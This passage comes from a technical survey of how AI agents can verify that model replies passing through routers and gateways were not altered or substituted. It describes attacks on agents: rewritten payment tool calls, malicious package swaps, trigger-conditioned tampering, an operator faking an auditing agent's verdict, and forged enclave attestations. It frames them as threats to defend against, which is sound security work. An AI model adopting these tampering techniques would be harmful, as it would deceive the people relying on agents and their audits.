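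A stream that a gateway has edited cannot carry checkpoints, and a verifier that finds both edits and checkpoints in one reply reports `tampered`. A checkpoint records the hash of the provider's first *k* fragments. The gateway may have joined some of those fragments or removed text from them, so the first *k* fragments that the agent receives may be different. If AEX allowed both, a client could wrongly take the provider's checkpoint as verifying text the gateway had written. Without checkpoints, the agent cannot verify any part of an edited stream until it ends. Guan leaves methods for verifying part of an edited stream to future work.

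### What a valid chain of receipts leaves to trust

A dishonest gateway can change "A" to "B", hash the altered reply as *g* and sign a receipt linking *p* to *g*. Every signature is then valid, the chain is complete, and the verifier reports `verified_complete`. Guan says the receipts do not show that an edit was correct, reasonable or minimal. If the agent's owner lists a gateway as a trusted editor, the agent is as exposed to that gateway as it was without signatures.

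The receipts still rule out edits by any router not on the list. They also make the gateway easier to hold accountable, because anyone who kept the provider's original reply can hash it, get *p* and show what the gateway changed.

The list should therefore be short. A company might include its own gateway but not a reseller it found on a marketplace. Each signer publishes its keys at a fixed address on its own domain, and Guan warns that a verifier must not trust a signer just because it publishes keys there. Trusting an honest operator also means trusting the security of its machines. Malicious code like that in the two LiteLLM releases could use a signing key stored on the gateway.

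For payments, a provider could limit this trust by signing the tool call separately, as in sign-c, and leaving only the prose open to edits. The gateway could then remove the tax number but could not change the recipient.

Another approach is to prove that an edit followed a rule. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The router commits in advance to banks of text it may add to requests, and an independent auditor reviews and endorses those banks. For each request, the router proves that it kept the client's messages and added only text from the banks, at permitted positions. A router that changed "pay A" to "pay B" could not produce a valid proof. Under AEX, by contrast, a router trusted by the verifier could sign a receipt for that edit.

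Generating the proof takes 4.24 seconds on average, but verification adds only 0.11 seconds to the client's wait if the client keeps the same model throughout a conversation. If the router chooses a model each turn and proves that choice too, verification adds 4.08 seconds. Yao and colleagues' percentages imply that an exchange took about 29 seconds without verification, so the added delay would be more noticeable with faster replies.

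VeriRouter covers only edits to requests. The client accepts a response only if it is exactly what the model produced, so a gateway that removes personal data from replies could not use VeriRouter. It also requires the provider to sign responses. The proof shows only that the added text came from the approved banks, and the auditor has to judge whether that text is harmless.

### What the AEX prototype tested

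Guan built a prototype with a gateway that verifies replies, two proxies that edit requests, and a simulated provider, and ran it all on one computer. After a few warm-up runs, he timed 20 exchanges in each of five scenarios, and all 100 ended in `verified_complete`.

| Scenario | Median verification time |
|---|---|
| Complete reply, no edits | 0.495 ms |
| Stream with a checkpoint | 0.843 ms |
| Request with two signed edits | 0.952 ms |
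| Complete reply with one signed edit | 0.710 ms |
| Stream with one signed edit | 1.491 ms |

The streamed exchanges took about 243 ms in total, but 240 ms of that came from two pauses that Guan inserted. The figures suggest that the cryptography would add little delay, but they do not show how long verification would take over the internet. In the scenario with two signed edits, the verifier fetched keys from three signers on the same machine. Over a real network, each fetch could take far longer than the verification unless the verifier had already stored the key.

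All the timed exchanges succeeded. Guan also ran 60 automated tests, all of which passed. Some checked that the software correctly reports altered requests, tampering and truncated streams. These tests show that the code follows his design on cases he chose. The simulated provider returned predetermined output, no language model was involved, and nobody else has yet published a compatible implementation to check the results against.

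Guan did not test AEX with commercial routers or an agent that runs tools. It is therefore unknown how often honest routers would break the chain by joining fragments or dropping fields, or how many router operators would agree to sign for their edits.

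## Can a reply be verified if the provider does not sign it?

Sign-c, AEX, AIRP and VeriRouter all need the provider to sign its replies. If the provider does not, an agent's owner can ask the router for evidence instead, which does not require the provider to add anything. The router can run its forwarding code in an enclave and attest to that code, or prove what it received over its TLS connection to the provider.

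### How Aegis seals a router

Xie and colleagues built Aegis, a router whose operator carries an agent's traffic but cannot read or change it. The agent's TLS connection ends inside an enclave on the operator's machine, not in the operator's ordinary software. Beside the agent runs a small program called a sidecar, which has stored *m*\*, the measurement of the enclave program that the agent's owner expects. For the payment, the exchange goes like this:

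1. The sidecar connects to the enclave and sends a fresh nonce, *n*.
2. The enclave returns a quote, a statement signed by the hardware platform. It contains the program's measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate that the enclave uses for this connection.
3. The sidecar checks the quote. If any check fails, it sends nothing more.
4. The sidecar sends the user's request over the same connection.
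5. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary software which provider account to use. The answer names a provider and supplies the account's credential.
6. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list built into its own program, connects to it over TLS and forwards the body of the request unchanged.
7. The enclave passes the reply back byte for byte, including `transfer(amount=100, to="A")`, and reports the number of tokens to the operator for billing.

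In step 3, the sidecar accepts a quote ρ only if

VrfyQuote(ρ) = 1, *m*<sub>ρ</sub> = *m*\*, *n*<sub>ρ</sub> = *n* and *h*<sub>ρ</sub> = H(*cert*).

The first condition establishes that the platform signed the quote. If the operator loads a modified program, the measurement differs from *m*\*. If it replays an old quote, the nonce is wrong. If it runs a genuine enclave but puts its own server in front, the sidecar receives that server's certificate, whose hash does not match the one in the quote.

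Aegis also prevents the theft of secrets from the request, which a signature on the reply does not do. The sidecar sends the prompt only to an enclave that has passed the check, so the operator never sees the passwords or keys in the prompt.

Streaming is simpler than in AEX. Every fragment travels inside the attested connection, so the agent can trust it on arrival without a checkpoint. The operator can still cut the connection, but the agent can recognise an incomplete reply because the enclave forwards the provider's end-of-stream marker only if one arrives. An agent that runs the first of two tool calls before the marker arrives could still pay the supplier twice, as in the standing-order example.

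### What the operator still controls and sees

Customer accounts, provider credentials, scheduling, billing and the management interface stay in the operator's ordinary software. The enclave exchanges only two kinds of message with that software, one to authorise a request and one to report usage. Neither has a field that can hold a network address or any part of the prompt or reply. The prototype has three approved destinations, so the operator's choice among them carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request.

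Aegis protects a message only as far as the destination on its list, so the agent's owner should read that list carefully. One of the three destinations in the prototype is OpenRouter, which is itself a router and handles the exchange in plain text. Xie and colleagues suggest that the enclave could require attestation from a second router before forwarding anything to it, but they have not built this.

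The operator can see the length and timing of messages, the token counts, the provider and account, and whether each request succeeded. Researchers have reconstructed text from streamed replies using only the sizes and timing of encrypted records. A router operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper because it can use its own provider accounts to collect matching text for training. Aegis doesn't disguise the sizes. Padding added inside the enclave would help, and the operator could not turn it off without changing the enclave's measurement.

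The paper's list of leaks may be missing one. The request runs under the operator's account with the provider, so if the provider stores conversations and lets the account holder look them up, the operator could read the exchange there. The operator could not change the reply this way, but an owner who relies on Aegis for secrecy should check what the provider stores.

Aegis also does not convert between formats, so in the prototype an agent written for OpenAI's Responses interface cannot use it to reach a Gemini model. Xie and colleagues left conversion out because, if the enclave rewrote messages, its attestation would prove that a particular rewriting program had run, but not that the agent had received the provider's exact reply.

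### From a measurement to audited source code

A program that redirects payments has a measurement too, so the agent's owner also needs an audit of the source code and a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical result. Xie and colleagues turn this into a procedure with four steps:

- **Audit.** The owner, or a coding agent working for the owner, reads the source of the relay.
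- **Reproduce.** The owner builds the program and compares its measurement with the one the operator published.
- **Pin.** If they match, the sidecar stores the measurement as *m*\*.
- **Attest.** At the start of each session, the sidecar checks the running enclave against *m*\*.

The operator must also sign each release and record it in a public, append-only log. Before pinning a measurement, the sidecar checks that the log contains the release and that the entries from its last check are unchanged. This prevents an operator from secretly giving one customer a special version, but outside monitors still have to check that the log shows everyone the same entries.

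An audit is feasible only if the program is short. The trusted relay in Aegis has 851 lines in five files. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for OpenGradient's tee-gateway, the most similar open-source system. Neither figure includes the enclave toolkit, the base image or the compiler. Xie and colleagues expect the community to audit those once for everyone, but until that happens, a fault in them could compromise a relay whose own code is sound.

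To test whether a coding agent could do the audit, the researchers planted ten faults in a small version of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. It missed a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a fault that let the operator control the model named in the request. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version. The researchers call this a pilot, and the planted faults may have been easier to find than a backdoor that a skilled programmer had tried to hide.

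The auditing agent also needs a connection that the operator does not control. If it reaches its model through the router it is auditing, the operator can change the model's reply from "this code sends data elsewhere" to "no problems found". The automatic review modes that Fu and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

### What the Aegis tests found

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router and on Aegis: rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package with a malicious one of a similar name, making such changes only when a trigger appeared, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary router and failed on Aegis. This follows almost directly from the design, since an operator with only encrypted data cannot search it or make these changes. The tests are more useful for confirming that the software matches the design. For example, the enclave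 did not follow a provider's redirect to an unapproved address, and the sidecar refused a connection whose certificate had changed after the check.

The paper also proves limits on what the operator can do. For integrity, the result is

Pr[altered request delivered or altered reply accepted] ≤ ε<sub>enclave</sub> + ε<sub>client</sub> + ε<sub>provider</sub>.

The three terms are the operator's chances of making the enclave run its program incorrectly, compromising the sidecar's connection to the enclave, and compromising the enclave's connection to the provider. All should be negligible. The proof assumes that the audited program is the one running, that it copies bytes faithfully, and that the public certificate authorities can be trusted. An authority that issued a false certificate for the provider's address could let an impostor receive the request.

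Aegis added a modest delay, with a median of 5.7 ms for a small request. Of that, 3.7 ms came from the relay and would arise even without an enclave. The delay grew to 52 ms for a 1 MB request and 183 ms for 4 MB, and each new session took another 12 ms to open. All 300 end-to-end requests, 100 to each of three providers, succeeded.

Companies including OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala Network offered attested gateways before Aegis. According to Xie and colleagues, these gateways' clients check the attestation only after sending the prompt, and their enclaves run larger programs that transform messages. OpenGradient's enclave, for instance, also chooses providers and handles payments. However, OpenGradient's gateway supports more providers than Aegis and signs a hash of each reply, which gives the customer a receipt to show someone else. Aegis leaves no such receipt, so it would not help an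 auditor settle the disputed payment to B. This comparison comes from Aegis's designers, who read OpenGradient's code but did not test the two systems side by side.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Aegis depends on nobody being able to forge a quote, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to the machine defeat the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

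| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that signs false attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Reading and writing of Intel enclave memory; false AMD attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that signs false attestations; signing keys from inside AMD-protected machines |

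The processors encrypt their memory, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that this encryption does not protect against changed or outdated data. The Battering RAM attack exploits this with a board that makes two memory addresses point to the same place, so the attacker can copy encrypted data from one region to another or restore old data. SecurityWeek reports that the attack takes only brief physical access, and that the researchers consider cloud employees, technicians and police plausible attackers.

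The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe the memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. When the processor signs an attestation, it reads table entries selected by a secret number. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry, watches which ones the processor reads and works out the secret number. A single signing operation is enough to recover the key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker also has to modify the operating system's kernel, but a router operator already controls the kernel on its own server.

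An operator with a stolen key could run an ordinary plain-text router outside an enclave and sign a quote containing *m*\*, the sidecar's nonce and the hash of the router's own certificate. The sidecar's checks would all succeed, and it would send the prompt. Chuang and colleagues did something similar with Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running applications in Intel's enclaves. They ran a front end for a language model without enclave protection, and it passed attestation, including NVIDIA's attestation for its graphics processors.

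Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel considers such attacks outside what its memory encryption protects against and does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities. It says an integrity mode on its newer server processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations. Their position does not help a customer who wants protection from the machine's owner, though it is reasonable for one who trusts the data centre and wants protection from other software on the machine.

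The Aegis prototype is less exposed than this suggests, because it runs on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that none of the three attacks targeted. The router's operator rents the machine and cannot open it, and AWS, not Intel or AMD, signs the quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, praises Nitro's attestation as simple to verify but warns that it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. The agent's owner therefore trusts AWS, as many companies already do, instead of an unknown router, whereas a self-hosted Intel server would still require trusting the router's operator.

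A quote could also include evidence of where the machine is. Intel has published a scheme in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the essay, this should let smaller data centres vouch for their machines as AWS does, but the tools have not yet shipped.

Software errors can defeat attestation without anyone touching the hardware. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Willems, Brighindi and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes failures in designs that attest during the TLS handshake, including a catalogued vulnerability with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It also argues that clients generally need to repeat attestation continuously. Aegis, by contrast, checks the enclave once per session and then relies on the certificate staying the same.

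### Proving what came over a TLS connection

The router could instead prove what the provider sent it. A saved copy of the TLS traffic is not enough, because the router holds the session keys and could have fabricated the copy. *Ticket to Hide* (Little, Roche and Varia, 2026) traces the current line of solutions to the DECO protocol. TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, is a working implementation of the same idea.

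These systems have a prover, which exchanges data with a website, and a verifier, which checks what the website sent. The prover is usually a person, such as someone showing a lender their bank balance. For an agent's payment, the router is the prover because it connects to the provider, and software beside the agent is the verifier. The router must prove to the verifier that the provider sent this reply to this request.

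In TLSNotary's main mode, the router and the verifier carry out the TLS handshake together, using multi-party computation (MPC), which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. In simplified form, they split the session key:

*k* = *k*<sub>router</sub> ⊕ *k*<sub>verifier</sub>

Neither share alone reveals anything about *k*. The provider sees a normal connection from the router. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the verifier withholds its share throughout the session, so the router cannot encrypt a false reply. The router also commits to the encrypted request and reply, so it cannot change them later. It then reveals their contents, and the verifier checks them against the commitments. If the router changes "A" to "B" at this point, the check fails.

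The router can hide parts of the exchange, such as its own credential with the provider. The verifier must see the rest of the request and compare it with what the agent sent. Otherwise, the router could rewrite the prompt to name B and give a valid proof of the provider's genuine answer to the altered prompt.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster proxy mode that the project added in April 2026. The router holds the whole session key, but its encrypted traffic passes through the verifier, which keeps a copy. Afterwards, the router proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind that session, and the verifier checks that the recorded traffic matches.

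Proxy mode has a drawback for agents, because the verifier connects to the provider. A customer who uses a router because the provider blocks their region would be blocked again. The verifier must also be sure that it has reached the real provider, since a router that controlled the network between them could insert a false reply, encrypted with the correct key, before the verifier recorded it. In MPC mode the router could not do this, as it lacks the whole key.

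If the agent's owner runs the verifier, the owner doesn't have to trust anyone else with the check, but the result convinces only the owner. A separate notary can take the verifier's place and sign a record of the session to show an auditor. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies this arrangement to AI agents. TLSNotary warns that, in either mode, a notary who colludes with the prover can sign a record of a session that never happened, so the router should not choose the notary.

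People in the industry call all these methods "zkTLS", even those that use an enclave and no zero-knowledge proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the name a misnomer for the enclave-based methods. An agent's owner should find out which method a "zkTLS" service uses, because an enclave carries the hardware risks described above.

### What a transcript proof costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply, using the native software rather than the slower browser version:

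| Prover's connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |

MPC mode spends much of its time sending about 30 MB from the prover to the verifier before the handshake begins. This takes around 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about one second at 1 gigabit per second. A router in a data centre would probably have a fast connection, so the gigabit figure is the best guide if the agent can also download quickly. But an agent that made 100 model calls, each in a new session, would receive about 3 GB. Distance also adds time, because the handshake takes about 40 rounds of messages. With a round trip of 200 ms, MPC mode took 13.3 seconds and proxy mode took 6.2 seconds.

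The benchmarks used small requests, whereas an agent sends the whole conversation with every call, so they don't show the overhead for a long coding session. Long replies should be less of a problem. The verifier is entitled to see the whole reply, so the router can hand over the key that protects it instead of proving its contents piece by piece. According to TLSNotary, the reply's size then has almost no effect on the prover's time.

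MPC-based verification works poorly with streaming. The MPC benchmarks delayed decryption until the whole exchange was complete, which reduces the work but prevents the agent from reading any of the reply before then. TLSNotary (2025) also warns that a server may close the connection if the process takes too long.

The software is not yet ready for production either. The roadmap in *TLSNotary*, from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind the project, lists a production release for the second half of 2026 and work on TLS 1.3 as paused. TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol and has been dominant since December 2020, according to Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3*. Until TLSNotary supports it, a proof is possible only if the provider's server still accepts TLS 1.2. The provider doesn't have to help, but it could prevent such proofs by switching off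 TLS 1.2.

### Choosing between the three approaches

Transcript proofs are currently too slow for an agent that calls a model every few seconds, but they could suit an occasional large payment. An attested router is fast enough for every call and is the only one of the three that can hide the prompt from the operator without the provider's cooperation. It is a sensible choice if the hardware is controlled by a cloud company that the agent's owner trusts. Both methods need the cooperation of the router's operator, and an operator that intends to tamper with replies will not give it. The agent must therefore refuse to use a router that cannot supply the evidence, just as it must refuse unsigned replies from a provider that signs.

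The table assumes that the provider is honest and that the agent's owner got the checking software from an independent source.

| | Who must cooperate | What the router can read | What else the owner must trust | Time in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signature (sign-c) | The provider | The whole exchange, unless the optional encryption is on | The source of the provider's key and signing policy | About 3 ms added |
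| Attested router (Aegis) | The router's operator | Sizes, timing, token counts and account details | The enclave platform, whoever has physical access to it, the audit and the certificate authorities | About 6 ms added to a small request |
| Transcript proof, MPC mode | The router's operator | The whole exchange | The protocol's software, the certificate authorities and the notary, if there is one | 3.6 to 14.5 s in total |
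| Transcript proof, proxy mode | The router's operator | The whole exchange | The same as in MPC mode, plus the network between verifier and provider | 1.0 to 1.6 s in total |

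## Does a valid signature show which model produced the reply?

The methods compared so far assume an honest provider. A dishonest one can run a cheap model, put the expensive model's name in the envelope and sign it with its genuine key. The payment to A would then carry a valid signature over a false model name. A signature shows only that the key holder vouched for the signed fields. Guan states that AEX does not prove that the provider used particular weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

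A provider can also run the right model badly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without the customer being able to tell from the text. The provider can quantize the weights (store them with fewer bits), skip some of the model's layers, shorten the conversation the model reads, reduce its reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar question.

### What an audit of resellers found

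*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited what it calls shadow APIs. These services resell access to commercial models with their own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. The audit found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Eleven of the 17 run on One API or its derivative new-api, the open-source router that Luo and colleagues used for their attacks.

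The team tested eight models on each of three of the 17 services, for a total of 24 endpoints. It used the fingerprinting tool LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

Six of those 11 matched a cheaper or weaker model. Two services' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other five matched a larger, newer or closely related model, and one service's GPT-5-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5. Classification errors or odd routing could explain some of these. On six endpoints where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues say a match supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it.

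Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface but only about 37% through the three resellers. This was the audit's largest performance gap, at 47.21 percentage points. The model's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, so a different model was probably not the cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

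Provider signatures would help against both problems. A reseller that passes off GLM-4 as GPT-5 cannot produce OpenAI's signature. If it lowers the reasoning setting in a request, the signed request hash won't match, provided the hash covers that setting. The audit used the official interfaces as its standard, so it doesn't show whether official providers substitute models themselves. It also excluded OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, and the researchers do not extend its results to the 14 services they didn't test.

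### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer can look for substitution without anyone's help by comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send both the same prompts many times and estimate the distance between the two sets of answers:

distance = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

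Here *x* and *x′* are reference answers to a prompt, *y* and *y′* are the endpoint's answers to it, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers agree. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets agree about as often as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The test repeatedly shuffles the two sets together to estimate how large a distance could arise by chance.

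With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, about three times in four. An audit cost less than $1. In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. A newer method, *One Token Is Enough* (2026), needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit.

For a closed model, the only reference for comparison is usually the provider's own interface. Comparing replies against it can reveal that a reseller has substituted another model, but not that the provider has. Comparing the provider's answers this month with last month's would show that something had changed, but not what.

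A provider can also evade the test by substituting another model for only some of its replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed genuine replies with replies from a quantized copy of the model. When the copy wrote 20% of them, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider's replies. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can evade the test more effectively by sending those prompts to the advertised model and all others to a cheaper one.

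### Evidence from inside the model

Several methods use the model's internal calculations to check individual replies. In Sun, Li and colleagues' *SVIP* (2024), the provider returns a compressed form of the values that the model's last layer computed for the prompt. A trusted platform has trained a small network to give the expected result only for values from the right model. The customer's check takes under 0.01 seconds. It wrongly rejected 3% to 5% of honest replies, depending on the model, and accepted fewer than 3% of replies from substituted models. The platform also gives the customer a secret that affects the expected result, because without one, forged values passed the check 99.90% of the time.

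SVIP's tests used models of 13 to 70 billion parameters and substitutes of at most 7 billion, so they don't show whether it would detect a quantized copy of the right model. The values SVIP checks describe the prompt, not the reply, so a provider could process the prompt with the right model and then write the reply with a cheaper one.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) also covers the reply. The provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes. A verifier with the same weights runs the finished reply through the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the reply because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers owned by strangers, used TOPLOC to check their work. Its verifiers ran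 up to 100 times faster than generation and could check a random sample of the replies.

Ong and colleagues report perfect detection of changed models, prompts and numerical precision in their tests. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, find that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. They also identify a more basic weakness, which is that the recorded values show that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the payment call, run the finished text once through the expensive model and return valid values.

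If the weights are public, a router could also change "A" to "B", run the altered reply through its own copy of the model and attach new values. TOPLOC's values therefore can't replace a signature, even when the provider is honest.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A model assigns every possible next token *i* a score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, and the software adds random noise *g<sub>i</sub>*, scaled by a setting *T*, before picking the highest total. If the provider and verifier share the seed that generates the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. For a token *t* in the provider's reply, the verifier calculates

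δ = max<sub>*i*</sub>(*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T g<sub>i</sub>*) − (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* + *T g<sub>t</sub>*).

The score for each token is zero if the provider and the verifier picked the same one, which happened more than 98% of the time. Small differences in how processors round numbers cause mismatches even when the provider runs the right model, so the verifier has to average over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The method can show that a provider is running the wrong model, but a single short call, such as a payment, has far fewer tokens and may not provide enough evidence.

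### Proving the computation without revealing the weights

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the verifier to hold the model's weights, so outsiders cannot independently check closed models. A zero-knowledge proof allows such checks while keeping the weights secret. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and proves that a model with those weights produced the reply.

Producing a proof still takes far too much computation for ordinary use. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports minutes of computation per query for large models. According to Song, proofs from FlashProve, a 2026 system, take 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to read the prompt. Most such systems also prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The real model's calculations can differ from that version's, and if they do, even an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof.

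Song's design instead checks random samples of the calculations that the server performed. In his preprint, proving a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. An ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet completed the argument that the fastest version of his system reveals nothing secret.

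Sampling reliably detects wholesale substitution but often misses small changes. If a fraction *f* of the items being sampled is wrong, *n* samples find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If half are wrong, 20 samples miss every error about once in a million attempts. But if a provider changed one token in a 1,000-token reply, the 105 token samples in Song's default setting would miss it about 90% of the time. That token could be the recipient of a payment, and Song says the proof does not protect against such a change.

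### Running the model in an enclave

An enclave can hold the model itself, not just a router, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre processors support this. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on a single H100, throughput fell by 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.38% with one. They did not test the much larger models that need many processors.

To identify the model behind a signed reply from an enclave, the customer has to verify three things in the hardware's statement: the measurement of the serving program, a hash of the weights it loaded, and the public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. A signature under that key then ties the reply to the program and the weights. If both are public, the customer can calculate the expected hashes independently. If the weights are secret, a matching hash shows only that they are the same weights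 as last time. An auditor can still test the model once, and customers can then use the hash to check that the provider has not replaced it.

Some services sold as attested put only a gateway in the enclave. OpenGradient's service does this, so its signature on a reply cannot show which model an outside provider ran. Before relying on signed replies, a customer should check in the service's documentation whether the measurement covers the serving program and weights, and whether the attestation includes the signing key. The hardware attacks described earlier apply here too.

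| Evidence | What it can show | Who must cooperate | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | An endpoint's answers differ from a reference model's | Nobody, if a trusted reference exists | Under $1 per audit |
| SVIP | The right model processed the prompt | The provider and a trusted platform with the weights | Under 0.01 s per query |
| TOPLOC | The right model processed the reply | The provider and a verifier with the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model |
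| Token-DiFR | The right model and settings chose the tokens | A verifier with the weights; the provider must share the seed unless sampling is switched off | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass for the verifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Song) | Committed weights account for most of the computation | The provider | 450 s for a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
| Model in an enclave | A particular program and weights produced the reply | The provider, on suitable hardware | 3% to 15% lower throughput for a small model |

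### Sharif's chain from training data to reply

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every stage of a model's life. Each signed record contains a hash of the one before it, so a verifier can trace a reply back to the training data. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft dated 31 March, and that version expired on 2 October.

| Record | What the provider signs | What still rests on its word |
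|---|---|---|
| Training data | One hash that summarises all the documents | That it trained the model on these documents and no others |
| Weights | A hash of the weights | That they came from this training and belong to the model it sells under this name |
| Quantized copy, if any | Hashes of both versions and the error in each layer | The stated errors, unless the verifier has both versions |
| Deployment | The weights' hash, the key that will sign replies and a hardware attestation | That the server loaded these weights and that nothing else uses the key |
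| Reply | Hashes of the request and reply, the weights' hash, the time and a nonce | That the model with these weights wrote the reply |

The keys for the weights, deployment and replies all descend from the provider's own root key. A provider that lies consistently can therefore produce a chain in which every signature is valid. It could publish an accurate record of its best model, give that deployment's signing key to a server running a cheaper model, and put the best model's hash in every reply.

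The hardware attestation is the only item in the chain that could come from outside the provider, but Sharif's verification steps don't include checking it. A verifier that did check it would also need to confirm that it covers the weights and the signing key. Comparing the weights' hash with known versions is optional when checking a single reply. The draft's proposed response headers also omit two of the signed fields, the model version and the deployment's identifier, so the verifier has to get them elsewhere before it can check the signature.

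The chain would still make a false claim riskier for the provider. Signing a specific hash for each reply creates a record that a regulator or former employee could later contradict, whereas a provider that signs only a model name could dispute what the name meant.

### Adding model evidence to a signed reply

A provider could combine the two by extending the binding that sign-c signs:

*b*<sup>+</sup> = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*)), *M*, H(*E*)⟩

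The first four parts are the session, turn, request and executed part of the reply, as before. *M* identifies the model and its weights, and *E* is the evidence, such as TOPLOC's values or an enclave's attestation. Signing a hash of *E* stops a router from replacing the evidence and the provider from changing it later. *E* should also include a hash of the whole reply, because sign-c leaves out the prose and an auditor needs every token to repeat the calculation.

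The agent would check the signature before paying A, and could also check *E* then if it is an enclave's attestation. If checking *E* requires running the model again, an auditor can do it later on stored replies picked at random. These replies come from ordinary traffic, so the provider cannot recognise a test and behave well only for it.

Random checks also help catch a provider that cheats only some of the time. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a fraction *f* of replies, and each check catches a substitute with probability *d* and never flags an honest reply. After *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* = 0.2, *d* = 0.95 and *n* = 30, that chance is 99.8%. Cai and colleagues' statistical test did no better than chance when 20% of replies were substituted.

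A signature is enough if the agent's owner trusts the provider but not the router. It would expose a payment changed from "A" to "B", or a reseller serving GLM-4 as GPT-5. Evidence of which model ran matters more when the owner buys an open model from a little-known host, or has tested a specific model and relies on the results. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers under one attack through Google's interface and about 0.67 through the resellers, so safety results from one endpoint may not hold for another. For closed models, running the model in an enclave is the only method here that can test the provider's own claim and is fast enough for routine use, but the provider has to choose to offer it.

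## How can the executed action be tied to the verified reply?

Suppose the verifier has accepted a signed call to pay A, and an auditor could later confirm which model wrote it. Before any money moves, the agent's software still has to parse the call, perhaps wait for approval, and turn it into a request to the bank. Sign-c, AEX and Aegis all operate before these steps.

### What can change after verification

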